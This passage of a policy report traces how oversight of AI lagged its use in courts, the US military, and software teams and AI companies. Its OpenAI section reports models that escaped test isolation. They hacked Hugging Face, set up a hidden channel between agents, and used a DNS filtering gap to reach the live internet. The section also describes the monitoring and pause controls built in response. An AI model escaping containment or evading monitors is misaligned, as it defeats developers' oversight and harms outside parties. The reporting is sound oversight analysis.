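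The federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. They did not publish it, and its contents are known mainly from a letter that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent to Senator Grassley. Under the guidance, judges and staff should not delegate decisions to AI, should take extreme care when using it on new legal questions, should verify everything it produces and should consider whether to disclose that they used it. The guidance also encourages courts to define the tasks for which people may use approved tools.

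MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* notes that all of this is voluntary. The Administrative Office also told Grassley that it did not systematically track, at the national level, cases in which judges had acted on suspected AI errors in filings, so the judiciary had no official equivalent of Charlotin's database.

Grassley called for formal measures, but the judiciary has been slow to produce them. In September 2026 Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who chairs the judiciary's AI task force, said it had made 30 recommendations and might present further guidance within a year, according to a Reuters story relayed in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck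 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that wider efforts to write federal court rules for AI are close to being shelved, partly because officials can't agree on a definition of AI.

By this report's test, oversight of federal judges' AI use has not caught up. The guidance creates no enforceable duty, and judges usually set the AI policies for their own offices. A party can appeal a bad order, but an appeal corrects the result and may never reveal how the judge reached it.

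Appeals sometimes expose invented legal authorities. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order that contained fabricated cases, and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### California and England

California has gone further than the federal courts. The Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted a rule on generative AI that took effect on 1 September 2025. Courts had until 15 December, just over three years after ChatGPT's release, to ban the technology or adopt a policy on it. The policy must cover all use by staff, and use by judges for tasks other than deciding cases. For judges' use of AI in deciding cases, which matters most to the parties, the council adopted only a nonbinding *standard*,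 presumably to protect judges' independence.

In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A broader British tracker had reached 100 cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), but it covers a longer period and includes suspected cases.

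In one of the Bureau's cases, a police officer uploaded interviews with a victim's mother to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a "tear-jerking" statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand but condemned the method. Such a statement is harder to check than a citation because the other side has no database showing how a grieving or frightened person would have put things.

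English judges received their first official guidance on AI in December 2023, about 19 months before their American federal colleagues. Unlike the American guidance, it was public from the start. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. Because the rules are public, parties can compare a judge's conduct with them, but they still can't see what a judge does while drafting.

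## What happened in the armed forces?

People in the US armed forces started using AI on their own initiative, but in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered everyone in the Department of Defense to use it. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has at least three million personnel.

### The first pauses

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, the Navy's acting chief information officer warned in a memo that chatbots save every prompt and that a human has to check their output, according to Federal News Network. The Navy still relied on that memo in January 2025, when it reminded sailors not to use public AI tools such as DeepSeek (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

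On 29 September 2023, the Space Force's technology chief, Lisa Costa, told members of the service not to put government data into web-based AI tools without specific approval. She planned to issue new guidance within 30 days, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, said the pause affected about 500 users of the platform, which offers several companies' models on government cloud servers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, he put the number of users across the department at 10,000, a figure the Pentagon could not confirm. Some of them paid the $30 monthly fee themselves.

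Chaillan said the Air Force had approved Ask Sage, but a Pentagon spokesman said the services could authorise it only temporarily and only for information fit for public release. So the pause probably stopped some people from using a vetted tool, as well as stopping anyone who was using ChatGPT. Chaillan predicted that they would switch to personal devices. He was defending his own product, but several of the Australian managers in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study, who had no product to sell, gave the same warning.

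By Liu's measure, the Space Force reacted quickly, imposing an enforceable obligation after ten months, compared with 22 months for the binding notice in Victoria. But a pause is the easiest rule to write, because nobody has to decide which uses to allow. The *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers how marines should develop and use the technology, came out two years after ChatGPT.

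The Army encouraged soldiers to use AI while the Navy and Space Force held back, according to *Army Advocates Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Soldiers* (2024). One person quoted there thought that leaked performance evaluations would pose little risk, and that an enemy who read them might even overestimate American troops because evaluations tend to be flattering.

### Chatbots built inside the military

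In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot on the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted to give troops an approved alternative so they would not put sensitive data into public chatbots. Personnel from the other services could also use it, and more than 80,000 people tried it within three months.

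The Army began developing its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in the same year. In DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*, an Army spokesperson called it an experiment that "gained traction in the absence of an enterprise AI platform", meaning a tool for the whole Army. CamoGPT later went back to being a research tool.

NIPRGPT and CamoGPT were no longer shadow AI, but nobody had to use them, so adoption was still largely bottom-up. The Air Force also used NIPRGPT to learn what its rules should cover. This is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because it lets an institution learn while it can still change course easily.

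More than 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, but lock-in was weak enough that the Air Force could easily close it on 31 December 2025. Users bore the burden of the change. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that they had three weeks to move their work and no export tool.

### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

The Army had already blocked NIPRGPT from its own networks in April 2025 because of concerns about cybersecurity and *data governance*, the rules on who may handle which data. Waterman (2025) reported the decision that June in *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*.

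Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave his reasons in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He praised NIPRGPT as a way to get experience, but did not think it was secure enough for the personal information and contract data that people were processing with it. The Army also has to keep official records and answer freedom of information requests, and he had just signed a policy confirming that these duties apply when staff use AI. Another Army technology officer said the Army was moving from experiments to routine use and needed "a governance framework" first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

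The Department of the Air Force responded in its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) that NIPRGPT had an *authority to operate*, a formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a military network. One service had therefore reviewed and accepted a tool that another rejected. A soldier could reasonably have thought that an officially approved chatbot was safe for any unclassified work.

The Army opened its own approved tool, the Enterprise LLM Workspace, in May 2025, about a month after the block, so soldiers had little time to develop workarounds.

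Garciga was less confident about AI that arrived through vendors. Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were each adding AI features to software the Army already used. His staff were renegotiating contracts to protect the Army's data, but he expected to "miss some things".

### The order to use GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on military computers. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether hackers had got in (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). The pop-up advertised GenAI.mil, a new platform that initially offered Google's Gemini for unclassified work. In a memo the same day, Hegseth told everyone to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

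In the armed forces, AI use shifted from something staff took up themselves to something they were ordered to do. The order was loose at first. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said he didn't feel forced to use GenAI.mil and would wait for specific instructions. But DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that by February 2026, five of the six branches had made it their main AI platform, and the Navy called it "mandated". In April, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said staff were "pressurized to use it".

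Early users complained that they had received no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. According to the official launch account, which Joint Base San Antonio published, online training was available. Both accounts may be true if the training was hard to find or did not cover military tasks. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3% of the 1.5 million people officials said were using the platform. Others were on a waiting list.

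Lack of training matters more when a tool has settings that users need to change. One defence official said that Gemini seemed to draw on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and that most users would not know the setting existed. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy", which is probably too strong, since web sources can correct a chatbot's mistakes. But the default is unsafe for work that must rely on vetted military documents. Google pointed DefenseScoop to a document on how it selects its sources but did not answer specific questions.

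GenAI.mil also reached combat units, where some troops were already using public chatbots for emails, awards and performance reviews. An infantry corporal who had only used commercial models before told DefenseScoop that he wrote entire standard operating procedures for his company with AI and had received a lot of praise for it. He started from his own outline and stressed that people must check the output.

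His case involved paperwork rather than combat, but a mistake in a company's procedures can affect everyone who follows them. GenAI.mil reduced one risk of such use because it accepts *controlled unclassified information*, but it did not provide anyone to check the procedures. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not secret.

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of the period before GenAI.mil, "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. He was describing confusion about where to find AI and what it was for, and a single approved platform removed some of it. He also said that clear policies now existed. But by his own account, the department gave people the tool first and then studied how they used it.

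Michael compared the risks to those of a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison works for forbidden searches, but unlike a browser, AI can write official documents that someone then has to check.

### How many people use it?

Officials have mixed up daily users with everyone who has ever used the platform.

| Date | Platform | Reported number | What the number is said to count |
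| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | NIPRGPT | over 80,000 | People who had tried it |
| December 2025 | NIPRGPT | over 700,000 | People who had used it |
| February 2026 | GenAI.mil | 1.1 million | "Unique users" |
| April 2026 | GenAI.mil | over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| June 2026 | GenAI.mil | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| End of August 2026 | GenAI.mil | 1.7 million | Users |
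| 22 September 2026 | GenAI.mil | 1.7 million | People who had used it, about 500,000 of them almost daily |

The August figure comes from *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the last row comes from *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The June figure is Michael's. It is almost certainly a total, not a daily count, because late that month the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform.

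The number of prompts is also too low for 1.5 million daily users. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since launch. That is roughly 350,000 prompts a day, or 480,000 per weekday if nobody worked at weekends. Each daily user sends at least one prompt, so the average number of daily users can't have been much higher than that. Daily use may have grown by June, but it is unlikely to have tripled in a few weeks.

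Michael also said that only 80,000 people in the department were using AI in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with NIPRGPT's 700,000. There are several possible explanations:

- The 80,000 may be an old figure. James Mazol, another senior official, dated it to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025, according to Harper. It also matches the number of people who had tried NIPRGPT by September 2024.
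- It may count only commercial tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, describes it this way.
- It may count regular users, while the 700,000 includes anyone who tried NIPRGPT once.

An outdated figure seems the most likely explanation. Growth to 1.5 million is almost nineteenfold from a baseline of 80,000, but only about twofold from 700,000. Neither baseline includes troops who used public chatbots on their phones.

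The figures conflicted again in September 2026, when Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than the total Mazol had given days earlier. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number on 2 July. New models may also have attracted users. ChatGPT joined the platform on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

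### A hundred thousand agents

GenAI.mil users had also built 100,000 agents by April 2026. Glassman announced the number in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* and said users had built them in two weeks. It probably took longer, because Google had opened Agent Designer, a tool for building agents without programming, on 10 March, according to its vice president Kelly (2026). The agents draft reports on past operations, analyse data and review images, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

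Many of these agents probably see little use. By May the platform had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine per agent. But even a half-hour review of each of the 100,000 agents would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of work for one person. Without such a review, the department could still restrict what every agent is allowed to do, or inspect only the most heavily used ones.

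### AI-drafted reports to Congress

Congress oversees the department partly by requiring it to submit reports. Rogelberg, citing the Government Accountability Office, writes that the number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. As an example of what excited employees, Michael said that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. This was not a measured result.

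Glassman gave the example of a team that had lost staff and owed Congress a report. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. A week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He did not say which report it was, and the praise came from the team that wrote it.

These reports matter because Congress uses them to decide what to investigate and fund. If AI leaves out a warning or misreads a table, Congress may not know to ask about it. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but a congressional committee often doesn't have the documents behind a Pentagon report and may not know that AI drafted it.

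The time saved may also include time that staff used to spend noticing problems. Reading 1,000 pages of source documents at two minutes a page takes 33 hours, so a team that finishes a report in five hours can't have read them all for that report. But experienced staff may already know the material, and much of the old 200 hours may have gone into formatting and routine prose. In that case, Congress loses little when the work is done faster.

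Glassman's alternative was to give Congress no report, which would have been worse than a decent AI-assisted one. The Next Web considers such drafts fairly low-risk because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic. It also notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates. A reviewer needs time to catch errors, and the department is promoting the tool as a way to save time.

### What the Inspector General is checking

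The department's Inspector General audits it independently of the officials who run its programmes. On 29 June 2026 the Inspector General's office announced an evaluation of AI, which might look like a review of GenAI.mil. But the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) sets a narrower task, to find out what has happened to open recommendations from five earlier reports:

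- a classified report from August 2023 on how defence intelligence agencies use language technology
- a report from November 2024 on how the department's AI office governs and buys AI
- two reports, from September 2025 and January 2026, on quantum technologies
- a classified report from February 2026 on an intelligence agency's integration of Maven, a military AI system

The announcement does not mention GenAI.mil. The list includes only one public report on AI governance, which came out more than a year before the platform. The evaluation could still cover GenAI.mil, because the investigators will visit the office responsible for it and may revise their objective. But the announced plan is to check whether managers acted on old advice, and it does not include checking the accuracy of AI-drafted documents.

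Oversight of GenAI.mil has not clearly caught up with its use. The department has rules on what data people may enter, and it knows how many people log in. There is little public evidence that anyone independent checks how they use the answers.

### Autonomous weapons: a rule that came first

The department acted much earlier on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012, defined them as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive was meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

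The definition is based on what a weapon does, so it doesn't depend on a particular technology. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept it almost unchanged. Officials in 2012 could write a usable rule without predicting how AI would develop.

Under the 2023 version, certain weapons need approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the normal weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve a weapon before formal development. Before the military can field it, the first two officials and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review when there is an urgent military need.

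An early rule was more practical for weapons than for chatbots because the military usually develops or buys weapons through a formal process, where officials can add a review. A corporal can start using a chatbot without one. This difference may shrink as the military adapts more commercial and open-source AI for weapons.

It is unclear whether the directive shaped the weapons that followed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unsuccessful attempts to find out how the department was carrying out the reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still saying little. Outsiders can't tell whether manufacturers designed weapons to pass the review or to avoid it, or whether officials waived it.

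There is indirect evidence that the rule had some effect. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. The White House evidently believed that the directive had slowed the deployment of some weapons, though that belief may have been wrong.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. Meanwhile, the military has expanded its plans. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the creation of a dedicated command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a December memo meant to speed up the work.

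Vendors have tried to set their own limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. In February 2026, after the dispute became public, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which a judge found unlawful in August. The Next Web reports that other AI companies signed agreements without such restrictions. A limit in one vendor's contract therefore offers little protection if the military can buy from a competitor.

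In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. Two other senators, Coons and Reed (2026), proposed a law on the review of autonomous weapons, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. In July a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A law would be harder to undo than the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress.

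## What happened in software teams and AI companies?

The agents on GenAI.mil ran on a platform the Pentagon controlled. But software developers often install agents on their own work computers, where an agent can edit files, run commands and use online accounts. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but if an agent deletes a folder or emails a customer, a reviewer reading the log the next morning can only try to repair the damage.

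### What installation gives an agent

Canale and Soulis explain that agents act with the rights of the person who runs them. A developer who installs one to tidy a single folder may therefore give it access to every file and account the developer can open. Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, because the developer has permission to open them all. The agent keeps this access after tidying the folder unless someone narrows its rights.

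Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found that about half of developers had installed at least one *MCP server*, a program that connects an agent to tools or data. Some of these servers were missing from the employer's central inventory. Tools that change things instead of only reading them rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

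Employers have trouble finding agents, which may explain why the Australian infrastructure operators reported no unapproved ones. Canale and Soulis built a detector that scans a Windows computer every hour. In a small test on one workstation, about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. If scans are independent, the chance of finding such an agent within eight hours is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. But detection would take three scans on average, and the agent could do a lot in that time.

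### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot. It connects to services such as email, calendars and smart-home devices. Its use spread rapidly in the last week of January 2026.

By default, OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys. The program's documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but many people exposed OpenClaw directly to the public internet. By 31 January, Censys had found 21,639 exposed installations, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, which works like a password. But *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a security alert from the university HKU, warned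 of more than 900 installations without any login.

Later counts vary too much to form a single curve:

- The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. It considered 63% of the installations it observed vulnerable.
- Censys data showed 63,070 on 31 March, according to CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, who describes this as a sharp fall from a peak in February.
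- A public website listed 250,586, according to AI Insight Log, in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, and at another time 605,904, according to fanweixiao, in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*.

Even the two Censys figures are hard to compare. The January search looked for pages with the assistant's two older names, so it could have missed installations that already used the new one. The March figure included only installations that responded on the day of the count.

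These scans can't count the people who kept the default, so they don't show what share of users loosened it. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of the exposed installations it identified were on cloud or other hosting services. This suggests that most of their owners had deliberately set up a server, and that the default protected many people who ran OpenClaw on a laptop.

Bitdefender, another security company, nevertheless blames "convenience-first defaults". This criticism makes more sense for what the agent can do than for who can connect to it. OpenClaw can read and write files, run commands and use a person's email, so it has wide access to the machine even if the user never changes the network setting.

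OpenClaw's developers later fixed a flaw that had let outsiders read some configuration data without a valid token, even if the owner had switched authentication on, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The fix came in version 2026.4.22, and the advisory followed on 4 May.

Steinberger could publish a safer version of OpenClaw, but he could not make people install it. Bitdefender reported that thousands of installations remained unpatched although fixes were available. Exposed databases had posed a similar problem in the 2010s. CyberDesserts thinks that warnings and changes by some operators helped reduce the number of exposed installations by March, but some people may have stopped using OpenClaw.

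### How much work Claude does at Anthropic

AI companies control their own agents much more closely. They also make the tools, use them and write the rules for them, so the three routes into use largely merge.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in October. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

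These figures measure how much AI is used, not how much of that use is overseen. If an engineer in 2024 needed 20 minutes to reread a day's code, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours. Engineers can't reread all of it, so automated tests and AI reviewers probably do much of the checking. The research estimate is less certain than the code figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

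### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to isolate them while the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

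The models had turned an internal service for software packages into a message board that supposedly separate agents used to communicate. The models also reached the internet through this service. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards.

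On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks. Monitoring during limited use by staff had revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI extended monitoring to all such training and evaluation runs for models above a certain capability. The extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

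On 20 September another model got around its internet restrictions. The agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the *domain name system*, which translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run stopped after two and a half hours.

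For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's August rules told staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether the September alert was in this category. If it was, staff missed the target by a wide margin.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents. The dates are compatible if OpenAI counts from the day it stopped the affected run, in which case the wider pause lasted about six days. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

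### The controls OpenAI reported in November

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. *Alignment* here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and *classifiers* are programs that flag dangerous requests or actions.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
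| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without an internet connection, behind several barriers. It has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically.

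For other problems, a person still has to decide whether to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a person's order. The system works on the computers that run the models, so researchers do not need to build a stop button into each experiment. Output also halts if the system itself fails. But a faster switch would not have shortened the deliberation in September, when most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had begun to look at the alert.

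Internal deployment is riskier in some ways because employees use a model outside the isolated systems, so it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its most capable models and generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses actions and sends risky ones back to the user. The user's approval alone would not count as oversight in this report's sense. Auto-Review adds a separate check, although the user still makes the final decision on the actions it returns.

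Before OpenAI published these controls, an outside review by METR, an evaluation group, had found gaps in its monitoring of internal agents.

### Why OpenAI could act quickly

OpenAI owned the models, the computers and the network, so it could stop many runs at once with a single decision. No central authority could do this for OpenClaw, and the owner of each installation had to secure it themselves. A hospital or school that buys AI from a vendor cannot do this either, although it can end a contract or block a website.

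OpenAI built its central control partly in response to the incidents. After the July incident, it had to go through its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The correction was incomplete, since another model reached the internet by a different path 11 weeks later. OpenAI reacted to each escape within hours or days, but it took months to build the system that now stops models centrally.

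The incidents were also unusually visible. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, and the July activity made one of OpenAI's own services fail. Condon reports that Transluce, which evaluates AI, described a failed attempt by AI agents to hack a US Department of Education website. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, which had not confirmed this. An agent that puts a subtle mistake into a company's internal code may leave no such trace.

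Other companies may not have needed the same pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that led to OpenAI's pause. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that doesn't pause has fewer problems or has noticed fewer.

### What outsiders can check

Oversight inside OpenAI has improved considerably by this report's test, because teams other than the researchers now watch the researchers' runs. But the company as a whole also uses its models, and most of the people who check its work are part of the company. An internal advisory group may review whether to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. Outside testing happens before public release, and only for the most capable models.

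The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so outside tests before release would never have covered it. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases".

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to staff and internal documents. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Jotautaitė (2026) reports a first pilot with OpenAI by her organisation, Apollo Research. She notes that monitors built from the developers' own models are now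 the main oversight of internal agents, so evaluators would have to test whether a monitor detects an agent trying to evade it.

Governments have started to require more disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, relies on AI companies to design their own safeguards and publish evidence about them, while state bodies can verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports this approach but concludes that California still needs stronger evaluators and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

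*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now emerge during development itself. The institute wants to develop better practices with AI companies but so far is not seeking to make them mandatory.

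## What form does oversight take when it arrives late?

Most of the rules in the five settings allow AI but regulate its use. The table compares these rules. It omits New York City's school ban and the Space Force's pause, which came early but were temporary.

| Setting | When use became common | First lasting rule | What it demands | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals and clinics (AI scribes in England) | By June 2025 | NHS England's letter of June 2025 | Use only scribes that meet NHS standards | Suppliers certify their products, and clinicians review the drafts |
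| Schools (United States) | Spring 2025, when 53% of surveyed teachers used AI | Tennessee's law of 2024, with no national rule | School boards must adopt an AI policy | Often nobody outside the classroom |
| Courts (US federal filings) | 2025, when about a tenth of sampled complaints looked AI-written | Rule 11, which is older than chatbots | Whoever signs a filing vouches for its legal arguments | Opposing lawyers and judges |
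| Armed forces (United States) | By December 2025, when over 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT | A department-wide memo of July 2024 | Buy, develop and use generative AI safely | Mostly the services and agencies that use it |
| Software teams and AI companies | By 2026 | California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, for AI developers only | Publish evidence about safeguards | The companies, while state bodies can verify their claims |

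The dates are rough because each setting measures use differently, and the entry for the armed forces is the least certain. The memo appears in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The memo's title begins with "Guidelines and Guardrails", so parts of it may not be binding.

In schools and the armed forces, the rule came before use was common, although many teachers still had no guidance.

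The courts are the only setting where opponents and judges do much of the checking. In the other settings, most of it falls to people who use the tool, sell it or decided to adopt it.

### Rules that leave the tool in place

An institution that regulates AI after staff have come to rely on it usually can't withdraw it without losing work or leading some staff to use it secretly. Late rules therefore tend to take one of four forms, all of which let staff keep using AI.

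Under *ratification*, nobody has to stop working, and staff who had hidden their use can admit it. The British ruling on scribes that only summarise came close to this. Approval may be the right decision, because an institution can know much more about a tool after two years of use than it did at the start, but only if it has collected the evidence. The institution can check its decision by asking whether it would have written the same rule before anyone used the tool. If it would have asked for a trial first, it has accepted the tool's popularity in place of a trial.

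With *supplier self-certification*, the company that sells a tool declares that the tool meets the standard. This suits an institution with dozens of products in use and few people able to test them. The NHS registry of scribes works this way. The declaration has some value because a buyer can hold the supplier to it and compare it with how the product performs. Until someone makes that comparison, though, only the supplier has examined the product.

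Self-assessment also happens where no supplier is involved. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon, describes how a central office sets policy on responsible AI while the services and agencies carry it out. Under a 2023 strategy, they are to do so according to their own assessment of their maturity.

Late oversight most often takes the form of a duty on users to check the AI's output. This duty needs no budget or list of approved tools. It applies to a chatbot on a private phone as well as to licensed software, still applies when a vendor changes its model, and makes clear who is to blame for errors. In practice, though, it covers only the use that people check properly, and few institutions measure how much that is. The duty amounts to oversight only if someone else checks that users fulfil it.

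An *inventory* is a list of AI systems that an institution compiles after it has started using them. It can shorten the observational lag, which matters because an institution can't regulate a tool it doesn't know about. But nobody has to give anything up to compile one, and it lets officials postpone the harder decision about which tools to stop using.

### Can people check what AI tells them?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such rules depend on abilities people lack. He examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

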